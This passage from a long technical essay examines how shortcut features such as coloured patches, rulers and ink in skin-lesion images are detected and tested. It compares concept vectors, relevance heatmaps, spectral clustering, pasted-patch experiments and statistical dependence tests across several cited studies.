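The added amount *c* cancels out for any direction, including one unrelated to patches. At layer 0, for example, projection recovered much of the true-class probability even though the vector didn't behave like a patch. Anders and colleagues recognise that undoing an addition with the same CAV is not sufficient evidence, and they separately examine what the CAV represents.

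To see which parts of a photograph the CAV responds to, they discard the layers after the chosen one and treat the linear patch detector as the network's output. LRP then traces the detector's score *v*·*a* back to the pixels, starting from the products of corresponding entries in *v* and *a*, to produce a heatmap. At layer 4, the heatmaps were diffuse, with some positive relevance on a mole and some negative relevance on a patch. At layer 10, they highlighted the patches precisely, while the moles had neutral or negative relevance. Projecting out the layer 10 direction also shifted the diagnostic network's relevance from the patches to the moles.

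These heatmaps are better evidence than the recovered probabilities because they come from unaltered photographs. But Anders and colleagues show only three photographs, all of benign moles with patches. They don't report how many diagnoses changed when they projected the direction out of such photographs. That count would have tested the shortcut without the circularity.

They ran a test of that kind on handwritten digits, colouring the digits in the test images and then projecting out the colour's CAV inside the network. This raised accuracy, whereas projecting out random directions lowered it a lot. The colour was therefore added in the pixels and removed in the activations, and a fair test of a patch would have to do the same.

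### What else the direction may contain

In the two-channel example, the moles were the same with and without patches. They may differ in the ISIC archive, because many of the photographs with patches come from SONIC, the study of schoolchildren, whose moles less often have a pigment network. Suppose the average activations are (0.9, 0.1) with a patch and (0.1, 0.5) without one. The difference is (0.8, −0.4), which gives a CAV of about (0.89, −0.45). Adding this CAV to a melanoma's activations inserts a coloured disc and removes some of the pigment network. If the diagnosis changes to "benign mole", either change could be responsible.

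Anders and colleagues encountered this problem in face photographs, where a network used shirt collars as a sign of "male". At layer 10, adding the collar direction lowered the average probability of "female" from 0.49 to 0.06, and projecting it out raised the probability to 0.60, well above the original 0.49. In the heatmaps, the CAV also responded to visible ears, which often appear in the same photographs as collars, so projecting out the collar direction probably removed other signs of "male" too.

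Later work found that such mixtures are common. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear classifiers on the activations of a ResNet50 network to recognise 148 kinds of object, such as horses, using 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then trained a second horse classifier whose positive examples were images without horses that the first had mistaken for horses. Classifiers trained this way, without ever seeing the object, were right 74% of the time on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones and 50% for guessing.

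The average cosine similarity between the two kinds of CAV was 0.62. For comparison, the CAVs for sinks and toilets, which are different objects found in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44. Much of an ordinary CAV's accuracy can therefore come from an object's usual surroundings, such as the grass around a horse. Similarly, a detector that separates patch images almost perfectly may be partly detecting children's moles or the effects of the camera that SONIC used.

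*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) describes a related effect in photographs of celebrities. "Beard" and "necktie" often occur together in pictures of men, so their CAVs point in similar directions, and suppressing one also affects the other. The paper proposes adjusting the CAVs until they are at right angles. This requires labels for both features, so it would help separate patches from children's moles only if someone already suspected the moles. SONIC photographs without patches would make a better comparison set, if there are enough of them.

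A linear classifier can also give weight to a feature unrelated to the concept because it helps cancel out another signal. Suppose one channel measures patch plus glare and another measures glare alone. The best way to detect a patch is to subtract the second channel from the first, which gives a direction proportional to (1, −1). But inserting a patch changes only the first channel, so the patch's true direction is (1, 0). Pahde and colleagues recommend Pattern-CAVs for this reason, since subtracting the averages of the sets with and without the patch removes the glare if it is equally common in both. Pattern-CAVs don't solve the problem of features that occur together, as the children's moles show. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that Pattern-CAVs were very similar to ordinary CAVs, and that ignoring position and training on outlines of the object both helped more.

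Even if a CAV represents only the intended object, the network may not use that object. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a VGG16 network on ISIC 2019 images without an artificial microscope circle, so it could not have learned the circle as a shortcut. They then audited the network with sets of images in which the circle was increasingly common among melanomas. A linear detector's importance score for the circle rose to as much as 12% of the total across all tested features, and the scores from two kinds of CAV stayed high. Their own method, which divides the variation in a layer among all the features at once, gave the circle less than 1% in the last two layers.

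The test by Anders and colleagues is stronger than these scores because it measured the network's output. Adding the CAV would not have changed the output of a network that ignored everything along it. The layer 10 result shows that the network responds to something that distinguishes mole photographs with patches from those without, and the three heatmaps suggest that this is mostly the patch. The evidence that CAVs also capture accompanying features comes largely from ordinary photographs, so it doesn't show that this CAV does. But because it might, the fall from 0.97 to 0.11 can't serve as a measure of a patch's effect. The size of the fall also depends on how much of the vector Anders and colleagues added, and a real patch may move the activations less far.

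### Pasting patches in and painting them out

Changing the photographs avoids the question of what a CAV contains. Nauta and colleagues pasted coloured patches into images, which cut sensitivity from 88.6% to 19.1%. Their experiments remain the most direct test of the patches. They randomly assigned 80% of the images to training and 20% to testing. They kept the convolutional layers of a pretrained VGG16 network fixed and trained only its final layers to distinguish benign from malignant lesions. To catch more cancers, they classified any lesion with a predicted malignancy probability above 0.4 as malignant.

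They cut patches out of benign photographs and pasted them into the 492 malignant test images, then removed by hand the images where the patch overlapped the lesion, leaving 361. The classifier's predicted probability of malignancy fell in 98.9% of these, and the average change was 0.46. The diagnosis changed in 69.5% of the images, or about 250. The classifier had recognised about 320 of the 361 lesions as malignant before the patches were added, so the patches made it miss nearly four in five of those cancers.

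For the reverse experiment, Nauta and colleagues trained an inpainting network, which fills a masked area with plausible pixels, on skin images without patches so that it would fill the gaps with skin. When it painted over the patches in benign test images, the predicted probability of malignancy rose in 99.7% of them, by 0.27 on average, and 21.1% of the diagnoses changed to malignant. Fewer diagnoses changed than in the pasting experiment, probably because a benign mole still looks benign without its patch, whereas a patch pasted beside a melanoma conflicts with the evidence from the lesion.

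Painting itself might disturb the classifier, so the researchers also painted over random areas in images without patches. Sensitivity fell only from 90.2% to 87.0%, and specificity, the share of benign lesions that the classifier recognises as benign, rose from 53.7% to 55.9%. They also painted skin over the areas of malignant images that the pasted patches had covered. The large drops in probability disappeared, so the drops had come from the patches rather than from the loss of the skin underneath.

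Finally, they painted over all the patches in the training images and trained a second classifier of the same design:

| | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant lesions caught without a patch | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Malignant lesions caught with a pasted patch | 19.1% | 51.2% |
| Malignant images whose diagnosis changed after pasting | 69.5% | 33.5% |
| Benign images whose diagnosis changed after painting | 21.1% | 0.6% |

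Retraining greatly reduced the effect of the patches, as expected if the original classifier had learned the shortcut from its training images. The retrained classifier's training images no longer linked patches to benign moles, but a pasted patch still changed a third of its diagnoses of malignant lesions. Nauta and colleagues suggest this happened because the patches were now unfamiliar objects, which can make a network's predictions unreliable.

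The learned shortcut may therefore account for only part of the 69.5% figure. Subtracting 33.5 leaves 36 percentage points, but this is a rough estimate because the original classifier was trained on thousands of patches, so a patch was less likely to affect its predictions just by being unfamiliar.

The painted skin might also have become a new shortcut, since it appeared only in benign training images. Nauta and colleagues found little evidence of this. However, painting over random areas lowered the retrained classifier's sensitivity by 7.5 points and raised its specificity by 4.6, about twice the changes in the original classifier. This hints that painted skin had become a mild sign of a benign lesion. If so, the 0.6% in the table would make the retrained classifier look slightly more robust than it is.

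The main finding still holds. Inserting and removing patches moved the predictions in opposite directions, as expected if the classifier used the patches as a shortcut, and the effect shrank when the patches were removed from the training images. The experiments establish the shortcut in one binary classifier. It is not yet known whether networks that distinguish all eight ISIC 2019 diagnoses respond as strongly.

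### Patches in an eight-diagnosis test

Researchers call test images into which they have inserted an artifact a *poisoned test set*. Pahde and colleagues used one in *Reveal to Revise* to test three networks trained on ISIC 2019. They located patches with heatmaps of a CAV, turned the heatmaps into masks, cut the patches out of randomly chosen photographs and pasted them into the test images. They then compared the uncorrected networks with versions that they had retrained with a penalty for sensitivity to the patch pixels:

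| Network | Version | Relevance on patches | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy with pasted patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Uncorrected | 45.5% | 80.1% | 71.5% |
| VGG16 | Penalty | 14.3% | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| VGG16 | Patch direction projected out | 41.9% | 80.3% | 73.0% |
| ResNet-18 | Uncorrected | 33.1% | 83.3% | 76.8% |
| ResNet-18 | Penalty | 30.3% | 83.4% | 77.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Uncorrected | 45.6% | 85.4% | 80.1% |
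| EfficientNet-B0 | Penalty | 34.5% | 84.6% | 80.1% |

Pasted patches lowered the accuracy of all three uncorrected networks, by 8.6 points for VGG16. This drop is much smaller than the fall in sensitivity that Nauta and colleagues measured, but accuracy understates the harm because about half the ISIC 2019 images show benign moles, for which a patch pushes the prediction towards the right answer. If VGG16's accuracy on the moles didn't fall, its accuracy on the other diagnoses must have fallen by about 17 points.

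Part of the drop may have nothing to do with a shortcut, because any opaque object over a melanoma could make it harder to recognise. Pahde and colleagues warn that a pasted patch may cover clinically informative parts of the image. Nauta and colleagues removed such images, but Pahde and colleagues don't describe doing so. Covered lesions would also affect the corrected VGG16, which lost only 3.6 points, so they are unlikely to explain the uncorrected version's whole 8.6-point drop. For the other two networks, the penalty hardly changed accuracy on the poisoned images, so the results don't separate the effect of the shortcut from that of the covered lesions.

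The row with the projected direction gives a test that the earlier ISIC experiment lacked, because the patch is in the image pixels and the projection has to remove its effect inside the network. The projection recovered 1.5 of the 8.6 lost points, whereas the circular test had recovered nearly all of the loss. Either the CAV captures only part of what a real patch does to the network, or much of the remaining loss comes from patches covering the lesions.

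These results also show that the relevance on an artifact is only loosely connected to the artifact's effect. The penalty cut EfficientNet-B0's relevance on patches by about a quarter without improving its accuracy on patched images. Retraining VGG16 with the patch direction added to the activations raised its accuracy on those images to 73.1%, although 42.8% of the relevance stayed on the patches.

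In an extreme case, Pahde and colleagues trained another version of VGG16 after inserting the words "Clever Hans" into 10% of the melanoma images. Its accuracy fell from 86.9% to 19.1% when the words were in every test image. The penalty reduced the relevance on the words from 76.3% to 12.0%, but accuracy on those test images rose only to 32.4%. An auditor who looked only at the new heatmaps might have thought the problem was nearly solved. Pahde and colleagues conclude that the signal was too strong to correct by retraining the last layer.

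### Evidence against strong bias

Bolelli, Lumetti and colleagues (2025) report in *Investigating the ABCDE Rule in Convolutional Neural Networks* that their experiments don't support the published claims that ISIC images are strongly biased. The ABCDE rule is a checklist doctors use for melanoma: asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution over time. Single photographs rarely record how a lesion has changed, so they worked with the first four.

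Bolelli and colleagues hid one lesion feature at a time. They mirrored a quarter of each lesion to make it symmetrical, drew a thick black line over its border, converted the image to grey, or rescaled it so that every lesion filled 80% of the frame. They then trained two kinds of network on each version of the combined 2019 and 2020 ISIC images. With unaltered images, an EfficientNet-B3 network had an AUC of 0.967 for melanoma. With one feature hidden, the AUC was between 0.945 and 0.972. They conclude that networks learn several medically important features and can rely on the others when one is missing.

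This is plausible, but a network that uses artifacts could produce the same results. Mirroring a lesion can duplicate a ruler or crop it out, but drawing over the border or removing the colour leaves most of the ruler visible. Bolelli and colleagues acknowledge that performance alone can't show whether a network relies on medical features or biases. They also use heatmaps, but describe their interpretation as subjective. They never insert or remove a patch and measure how the prediction changes.

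When Bissoto and colleagues blacked out the lesions, networks still reached an AUC of about 0.71. The most effective criticism by Bolelli and colleagues is that the size of a black box reveals the size of the lesion, and larger lesions are more often malignant. Using only the area of a box around the lesion as the melanoma score, they got an AUC of 0.715, or 0.622 when every box covered at least 70% of the image.

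The comparable condition for Bissoto and colleagues is the one with large boxes, so size seems to account for only part of their 0.71. The remaining 0.09 may have come from the background. The two groups used different selections of images, so these numbers are only roughly comparable.

Bolelli and colleagues also tested their networks on 25,849 photographs from a hospital in Modena, of which 7% contain rulers, 1.9% contain ink and none contain patches. The EfficientNet's AUC fell from 0.967 to 0.798. They consider this satisfactory but think the network needs further training on local images. The fall could be due to missing shortcuts, different cameras or a different mix of patients. An AUC of 0.798 on images without patches shows that the network had learned to do much more than look for patches.

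That finding is compatible with the patch experiments. The classifier that Nauta and colleagues tested also recognised most malignant lesions when there was no patch, but failed when they added one. A patch can override what a network has learned about lesions, even when it has learned a great deal. We can't tell from the Modena photographs whether this would happen with the EfficientNet, because none of them shows a melanoma beside a patch.

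## What clustering misses and what it flags wrongly

Researchers have to suspect a feature, such as a patch, before they can test its effect by pasting it into images. If they rely only on clusters to decide what to test, they will leave shortcuts that don't form a cluster untested and waste time on clusters that don't reflect a shortcut. To measure either error, they must know which features a classifier really uses, and nobody has a full list of those for the ISIC images. Most of the evidence therefore comes from handwritten digits, everyday photographs, X-rays and microscope images, often with artifacts that the researchers added.

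### Shortcuts that form no cluster

Anders and colleagues made ten versions of a collection of handwritten digits. In each version, they coloured about 20% of the examples of one digit, left everything else white, and trained a small network on the result. They then coloured every digit in the validation images to see how often the network predicted the digit that had been coloured in training. On ordinary white digits, the networks were right 98% to 99% of the time.

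The clustering used separate relevance values for red, green and blue, so the heatmaps still contained information about colour. For six of the ten networks, those for the digits 0, 1, 3, 6, 7 and 9, the coloured and white examples were at opposite ends of the spectral embedding. Five of those six networks relied heavily on colour, and their accuracy on the fully coloured images was below 30%. The networks for 2 and 4 showed no clear split, but they had barely learned the colour, so there was little reliance on it for the clustering to detect.

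Clustering clearly missed the colour shortcut in the network for 8. This network often labelled coloured digits as 8, but its separability score τ, which measures how cleanly a class's explanations split into groups, was close to zero. By contrast, the network for 1 had a high τ, although the colour misled it comparatively little.

Rarity can't explain why clustering missed the colour shortcut, because a fifth of the 8s were coloured. It may have missed it because the heatmaps came from real 8s, in which colour and shape support the same answer. A network could get most of its score from the shape in those images and still classify a coloured 3 as an 8. The same could happen with skin images, since a harmless mole beside a coloured patch usually looks harmless without the patch.

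The lead letter "L" on the children's hand X-rays is a missed shortcut that nobody planted. In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde and colleagues found it in pictures of individual channels, but no cluster of images corresponded to it. They had trained three networks to sort 12,611 X-rays into five age groups. Pasting markers into the test images lowered the accuracy of all three:

| Network | Relevance on the marker | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy with pasted markers |
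|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 29.6% | 78.6% | 62.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 23.3% | 75.9% | 66.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 35.1% | 78.1% | 73.6% |

VGG16 lost 16.4 points when markers were pasted onto the hand images. The same architecture lost 8.6 points when patches were pasted onto skin images, and those patches did form a cluster. The two tasks are too different for an exact comparison, and a pasted marker may cover part of the hand. Still, an artifact that clustering misses can evidently matter as much as one that it finds. Clustering may have missed the marker because its size changes gradually with the child's age, and gradual changes tend to produce a continuous band of explanations rather than separate groups.

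An artifact can also be too common to stand out. Pahde and colleagues (2025) added timestamps, like those that scanning devices print, to endoscopy images that showed disease. When they clustered the network's channels and looked for outliers, the timestamp didn't clearly appear as one. They had the same difficulty with the constant signal they inserted into electrocardiograms. Searching for outliers assumes that most of what a network does is sound, which isn't true when the network relies mainly on an artifact.

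Suppose every melanoma in a collection came from one camera with a slight colour cast. The cast would contribute to every melanoma score, so the heatmaps would not form separate groups. The eigenvalues would indicate a single cluster, just as they would for a network that relied only on the lesions. Prototypes can help, but a person still has to notice that the typical explanation includes a colour cast.

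The most direct evidence that clustering can miss a shortcut in skin images comes from the 2025 melanoma experiment. Clustering by pixel heatmaps scattered the images with rulers, while clustering by latent relevances grouped them together. Researchers could recognise the miss only because another analysis had found the rulers, so the comparison would not have revealed a shortcut that both analyses overlooked.

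### Clusters that mark no shortcut

False alarms are easier to study because a person can look at the cluster. In the ImageNet class "swimming trunks", the cluster showing men's upper bodies was only the third most separate of 32, so an analyst who examined only the first would have found nothing wrong.

Anders and colleagues also checked how well τ predicts artifacts across classes. They examined the 20 ImageNet classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. They judged by hand whether each class contained a possible shortcut, based on ImageNet's description of the class and their own understanding of the pictures. For each set, they then calculated how well τ ranked the classes with a possible shortcut above those without one.

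The ranking worked well among the 20 highest-ranked classes but was close to chance in the other two sets, where possible shortcuts appeared only sporadically. Anders and colleagues conclude that a high τ is an excellent indicator of a shortcut but that a low τ doesn't rule one out.

The AUC calculation supports both parts of the warning. An AUC compares classes that have a possible shortcut with classes that don't, so it requires at least one of each. So the 20 lowest classes must have included at least one with a possible shortcut, and the 20 highest must have included at least one without.

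This check is less informative about how much time the ranking saves, because an analyst would also want to know what share of the classes in each set had a possible shortcut. The labels were also subjective. They recorded whether a suspicious feature was present, not whether changing it would change the predictions, so an alarm counted as correct could still be harmless.

Sound strategies can also produce a high τ, because doctors too use different signs for different patients. For example, a few melanomas have little or no pigment, so a good classifier might recognise them by their blood vessels. The attribution maps for these melanomas could then form a small, isolated cluster for medical reasons. Pahde and colleagues warn that unusual behaviour may be clinically valid but rarely needed, and that domain experts often have to decide whether it is valid. Mistaking a valid strategy for a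 shortcut could waste time and even lead someone to suppress a sign that the network needs to classify these cases correctly.

The best-documented false lead in skin images is the GEBI cluster full of rulers. The rulers turned out to have little average effect on that network's output.

### A trial with known answers

Delzer and Bender provide the most thorough independent test of SpRAy, although they used no dermoscopic images. They wanted to compare methods for correcting shortcuts. Most of these methods need to know which images contain the shortcut feature, so Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to obtain those labels and compared them with the true ones. Their five datasets pair a genuine task with a misleading feature:

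| Dataset | Task | Misleading feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Tell a dark square from a bright one | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Recognise a smile | Opacity of a watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Recognise blond hair | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Detect breast cancer metastases in tissue | Colour cast from each hospital's equipment |
| Follicles | Tell two stages of ovarian follicle apart | Size of the follicle |

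The experiments used the 1,507 Follicles images unchanged. For each of the other datasets, they used 1,000 selected images and made the misleading feature extremely predictive. In the "symmetric" version of CelebA Smiling, 490 smiling faces have a bold watermark and 10 have a faint one, while 490 unsmiling faces have a faint watermark and 10 have a bold one. In the "asymmetric" version, only one class is imbalanced, and the other has 250 images with each type of watermark.

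The networks learned the shortcuts thoroughly, so SpRAy had strong shortcuts to find. On symmetric Squares, the network correctly classified 97.5% of validation images, which had the same imbalance as the training images. On test images with equal numbers from all four groups, its accuracy was 51.1%, little better than guessing.

SpRAy reliably found the misleading feature only in Squares. In each of the four groups, at least 81.8% of its labels were correct in the symmetric version of the dataset and at least 98.4% in the asymmetric version. It produced no usable labels for either version of CelebA Blond. The CelebA Blond network's explanations may have had no common pattern, because it relied less on its misleading feature, gender, than the other networks did on theirs, and because gender shows up in many ways, from beards to make-up.

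The remaining datasets gave mixed results. In symmetric CelebA Smiling, SpRAy labeled 30 unsmiling faces as having a bold watermark, but only 6 of them (20%) did. It missed 4 of the 10 faces with bold watermarks. Delzer and Bender had expected better, because the source tag on the horse photographs was also a kind of watermark. But the tag was either present or absent, whereas every face had a watermark, ranging from invisible to solid.

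They attribute much of the difficulty to the tiny minority groups, since ten images may have too little in common to form a pattern. The Camelyon17 results suggest this can't be the whole explanation. In the asymmetric version, one class had only 10 images with the rarer colour cast, yet 9 of the 11 images SpRAy assigned to that group belonged there. In the other class, which was evenly split, only about two-thirds of the labels were correct. The subtlety of the colour cast may therefore have mattered at least as much as the imbalance.

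### Grouping by something else

Some clusters were clear but had formed around a different feature. A few Camelyon17 images from one hospital have a black bar across part of the picture. In the symmetric selection, all of them happened to be in the healthy class. SpRAy grouped these images by the bar, which was more conspicuous than the colour cast. In the CelebA Blond plots, faces often clustered by background colour instead of gender.

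These were failures for Delzer and Bender, who needed labels for the feature they had chosen. But a black bar that occurs in only one class would be a useful discovery for an auditor with no list of artifacts. The networks may have used the bar and the background, but there were no labels to test this. The practical danger is that a conspicuous artifact can hide a subtler one. In dermoscopic images, black frames might form a neat cluster while a difference in colour between two clinics went unnoticed. Repeating the analysis after removing or correcting the first artifact could help, as it did when the patch cluster appeared in the plot made after correcting for ink.

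### Choosing the clusters by hand

Delzer and Bender tried four clustering algorithms on the spectral embeddings and found that automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels. They got much better results by plotting the embeddings and outlining the groups by hand in ViRelAy, a program that shows the plot beside the images and heatmaps. The labels described above come mostly from this manual work.

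They suspect that the algorithms couldn't cope with such unequal groups. A simple example shows how this can happen with k-means, which tries to make the total squared distance from points to their cluster centres as small as possible. Suppose 490 points are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 10, and another 10 points are all at 20. A person would immediately see two groups:

| Division into two clusters | Total squared distance |
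|---|---|
| The 490 points, and the 10 points | About 4,080 |
| The lower 245 points, and the upper 245 together with the 10 | About 2,520 |

K-means tends to split the large group in two, because splitting those 490 points reduces the total squared distance to cluster centers more than separating out the other 10 does. DBSCAN, which groups points in dense regions and treats empty space as a boundary, doesn't have this tendency. It was the only one of the four algorithms that occasionally gave acceptable labels.

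Manual selection also adds uncertainty. The two plotting methods, t-SNE and UMAP, often agreed about whether the groups were separate. UMAP tended to draw sharper boundaries, but it also split the majority group into several pieces, which someone who didn't know how many strategies to expect could mistake for real differences. The choice of layer mattered even more. For Squares, an intermediate layer separated bright backgrounds from dark ones much better than the layer just before the output, while the other datasets usually worked best with one of the last two layers that Delzer and Bender tried.

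They could recognise a good plot because they knew what they were looking for. They doubt that someone without that knowledge could have reached the same results, even for the datasets where they eventually succeeded. An auditor of skin images faces dozens of possible plots and has no correct labels to help choose between them. An auditor may therefore succeed less often than they did, even though their data was deliberately difficult.

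Ink appears in about 2.5% of ISIC 2019 images, close to the 2% minorities in this study. If ink were spread evenly across diagnoses, it would appear in more than 300 images of benign moles, far more than ten, but in only about six of the 239 images of dermatofibromas. The results are therefore most worrying for rare diagnoses, and less so for common ones with hundreds of affected images.

### What bad labels do to a correction

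Delzer and Bender then used the labels to correct the networks. They measured average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies in the four groups, so that the tiny minorities counted as much as the majorities. SpRAy gave labels good enough to use in five of the nine cases. Averaged over those five, the results were:

| Correction method | With true labels | With SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 63.7% |
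| Retrain the last layer on equal numbers from each group | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Retrain the network with more weight on the groups it does worst on | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| Project out the feature's CAV, then retrain | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| Retrain with a penalty for sensitivity to the CAV | 79.1% | 75.8% |

On average, correcting the network with the imperfect SpRAy labels still helped, though all four methods did somewhat worse than with the true labels. Individual results varied widely. On Follicles, the penalty method raised average group accuracy from 72.5% without correction to 79.8% with the true labels, but lowered it to 68.8% with the SpRAy labels. On symmetric Squares, the same method did 7.2 points better with the SpRAy labels than with the true ones.

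Better results from worse labels suggest that chance played a large part. Except in Follicles, each minority group had only two validation images, so its validation accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. These scores determined which of many versions of each corrected network was selected. In symmetric CelebA Smiling, one of the top 20 versions made with SpRAy labels was almost as accurate on the test images as the best version made with true labels, but the mislabelled validation images led to a much weaker one being selected.

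Counterfactual knowledge distillation, a fifth method, needs no group labels and averaged 85.0% on the same five cases. It alters images until the network's prediction changes, then a teacher judges whether the correct answer has changed too. The teacher would normally be a human expert, but in these experiments it was a second network trained on balanced data, an advantage the other methods didn't have. The result still shows that shortcuts can be found without clustering if an expert can judge the altered images.

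### When the heatmaps mislead

All the errors so far could happen even if the heatmaps were perfectly accurate. If the heatmaps misrepresent how the network classifies images, the clusters will reflect those misrepresentations.

The patch experiments showed that the relevance a heatmap assigns to a feature is only loosely related to that feature's effect on the diagnosis. The mismatch was much larger in an EfficientNet-B0 that Pahde and colleagues trained for *Reveal to Revise* with the words "Clever Hans" in some of the melanoma images. When the words were in every test image, the model's accuracy was 30.2%. Retraining its last layer with the direction representing the words added to the activations raised this to 79.4%, so the words had lost most of their influence on the diagnosis. But the share of relevance on the words rose slightly, from 63.9% to 65.6%. A cluster of heatmaps with relevance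 on the words could therefore still have appeared after the correction had largely worked.

Pahde and colleagues suggest that this kind of retraining encourages a network to develop other strategies without directly penalising the use of the artifact. Another possibility arises because LRP breaks down one class's score, while the diagnosis depends on the differences between scores. Suppose a network gives a lesion 3 points for melanoma and 1 for benign mole, and that inserting the words adds 4 points to both. The scores become 7 and 5, but the probability of melanoma stays at 88%. A melanoma heatmap would still assign 4 of the 7 points to the words, whereas a heatmap of the difference between the two scores would assign them none.

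Anders and colleagues cite work showing that someone can deliberately alter a network so that its attribution maps become arbitrary while its predictions stay the same. They warn that training a network to keep relevance away from an artifact therefore doesn't guarantee that the network stops using it.

Two networks can make identical predictions and still produce different heatmaps. Suppose a network's score is three times the value of a lesion pixel, and two background pixels always have the same value. Someone adds five times the first background pixel to the score and subtracts five times the second. These terms cancel out in every photograph, so no prediction changes. If all three pixels have a value of 1, the original relevances are 3, 0 and 0, and the new ones are 3, 5 and −5. Both sets add up to the score of 3, so checking that relevance is conserved can't reveal the change. By choosing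 the background pixels, that person could create bright spots that have nothing to do with the diagnosis, and clustering might group images by them.

This is a risk mainly when the auditor doesn't trust the network's supplier, and it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such heatmaps. But ordinary networks also have many correlated features, and the way a network combines them can affect the map more than it affects the prediction.

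Looking at the heatmaps is not a reliable safeguard. On the CelebA faces, Delzer and Bender found that maps that made sense to a person didn't necessarily produce good clusters, while visually poorer maps of Squares often produced excellent ones. Clustering needs maps that are consistent within a group and different between groups, and consistently wrong maps can meet both conditions. If an attribution method always put relevance on sharp edges, for example, images with black frames might cluster together even if the network ignored the frames. Repeating the analysis with an unrelated attribution method could expose such an error. Comparing different versions of LRP is a weaker check because they may share the same fault.

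## What clustering adds to audits that start from a list

An audit can begin with a list. Somebody writes down the artifacts that might matter, labels the images that contain them and tests the classifier for each one. Clustering is harder to interpret and misses a good deal, so it is only worth using if it finds things that a list leaves out. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. A list-based audit measures only what is on the list.
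2. Classifiers use features that nobody has listed.
3. Clustering needs no list.
4. A person can recognise what the images in a cluster share.

Two audits show what a list can do, and they also supply much of the evidence on the first two premises.

### Seven artifacts labelled by hand

Bissoto and colleagues looked for their seven artifacts in 2,594 ISIC images and in 872 images from the *Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy*, a teaching collection with many difficult cases. That took about 24,000 yes-or-no judgements.

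With these labels they could measure how easily a network picks up each artifact. Even with 90% of the image blacked out, a patch detector had an AUC of 97.9 and a ruler detector 88.1. Detectors did worse on images from a different collection. The ruler detector's AUC fell from 98.2 on ISIC images to 70.3 on the Atlas, so a detector trained on one hospital's images may label another's poorly.

The labels also made it possible to build *trap sets*, in which artifacts correlate strongly with the diagnosis in the training images and the correlation is reversed in the test images. For example, if rulers appear mostly with melanomas in training, they appear mostly with benign lesions in the test. A network that relies on artifacts will do badly on the test images, possibly worse than guessing.

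Bissoto and colleagues used the trap sets to test two remedies. One replaces everything outside the lesion with the average training image. The other, Learning Not to Learn, attaches a detector for each listed artifact to the network's middle layers and trains the earlier layers to make those detectors fail. The AUCs for a ResNet-18 network were:

| Version | Trap test set | Atlas, dermoscopic | Atlas, ordinary photographs |
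|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 44.7 | 72.2 | 65.8 |
| Background replaced | 62.4 | 70.5 | Not tested |
| Learning Not to Learn | 51.4 | 76.0 | 68.2 |

The labels exposed the problem but were not enough to solve it. Learning Not to Learn used all seven sets of labels, and the network's performance on the trap set was still close to chance. Replacing the background worked better on that set, even though it needs only an outline of the lesion.

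The network's categories also differed from those on the list. Bissoto and colleagues picked images with particular artifacts and looked up which other images the network represented most similarly. For an image with dark corners, the similar images seemed to share an oval outline, which could come from dark corners, gel bubbles, ink or the edge of a large lesion. A list with separate entries for dark corners and ink would split that feature and leave out the large lesions.

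### Testing whether the score depends on a feature

A patient's age and a lesion's asymmetry don't occupy particular pixels, so a heatmap can't highlight them. Reimers and colleagues used statistical tests instead. Of the twelve features they tested, only the coloured patches correspond to a region of the image.

A simple correlation between a feature and the classifier's score would be misleading. Suppose a classifier ignores rulers and gives every melanoma a score of 0.8 and every mole 0.2. If two-thirds of the images with rulers are melanomas, but only one-sixth of those without, the average score is 0.6 with a ruler and 0.3 without. Within each diagnosis, however, the ruler makes no difference. Reimers and colleagues therefore tested whether a feature *X* and the prediction *Ŷ* still depend on each other once the true label *Y* is known. The simplest of their three tests subtracts the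 class averages and squares the correlation between the remainders:

*R*² = corr(*X* − E[*X* | *Y*], *Ŷ* − E[*Ŷ* | *Y*])²

The result counts as significant if it exceeds 99% of the values from randomly shuffled data. The other two tests can also detect nonlinear relationships. Reimers and colleagues say that a classifier uses a feature if at least two of the three tests are significant.

They first tried four features that should carry little or no information, such as the angle of the lesion and the digit a handwriting recogniser assigns to its outline. They report two positive results in 92 checks, although their results table shows three. By either count, the method seldom gives a false positive.

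They then tested nine melanoma classifiers, six classifiers for seborrheic keratosis (a harmless growth), and an ensemble modelled on the winning entry of the 2019 ISIC competition, which has one output for each of eight diagnoses. The table gives the number that used each feature:

| Feature | Melanoma classifiers (9) | Keratosis classifiers (6) | Ensemble outputs (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | 9 | 0 | 0 |
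| Border | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Number of colours | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Age | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Sex | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Skin colour | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Coloured patches | 9 | 5 | 8 |

All the melanoma classifiers used asymmetry and border, as dermatologists do, but they also used age and patches.

Clustering is likely to miss a feature like age, because age changes gradually and may shift each score only slightly. A correlation of 0.05 between age and score would explain only 0.25% of the variation in scores, too little to set any group of heatmaps apart. But a statistical test on 10,000 images would detect it easily, since chance rarely produces a correlation above 0.03 in a sample that large. Because the test can detect such small effects, a significant result is weak evidence of harm.

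If every image that contains a patch is labeled as such, an auditor can also calculate what share of those images the classifier gets wrong. A cluster contains an unknown fraction of the patch images, probably the ones where the patch mattered most, so an error rate calculated from it applies only to the cluster.

A listed feature can still be a proxy for an unlisted one. Reimers and colleagues measured skin colour from a ten-by-ten-pixel square in the top left corner of the photograph, but the colour of that square also depends on the lighting and the camera. The classifiers were not given the patients' ages, so they could only use something visible that correlates with age. Reimers and colleagues suggest body hair, but it could also be the pattern of the moles.

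### The four premises

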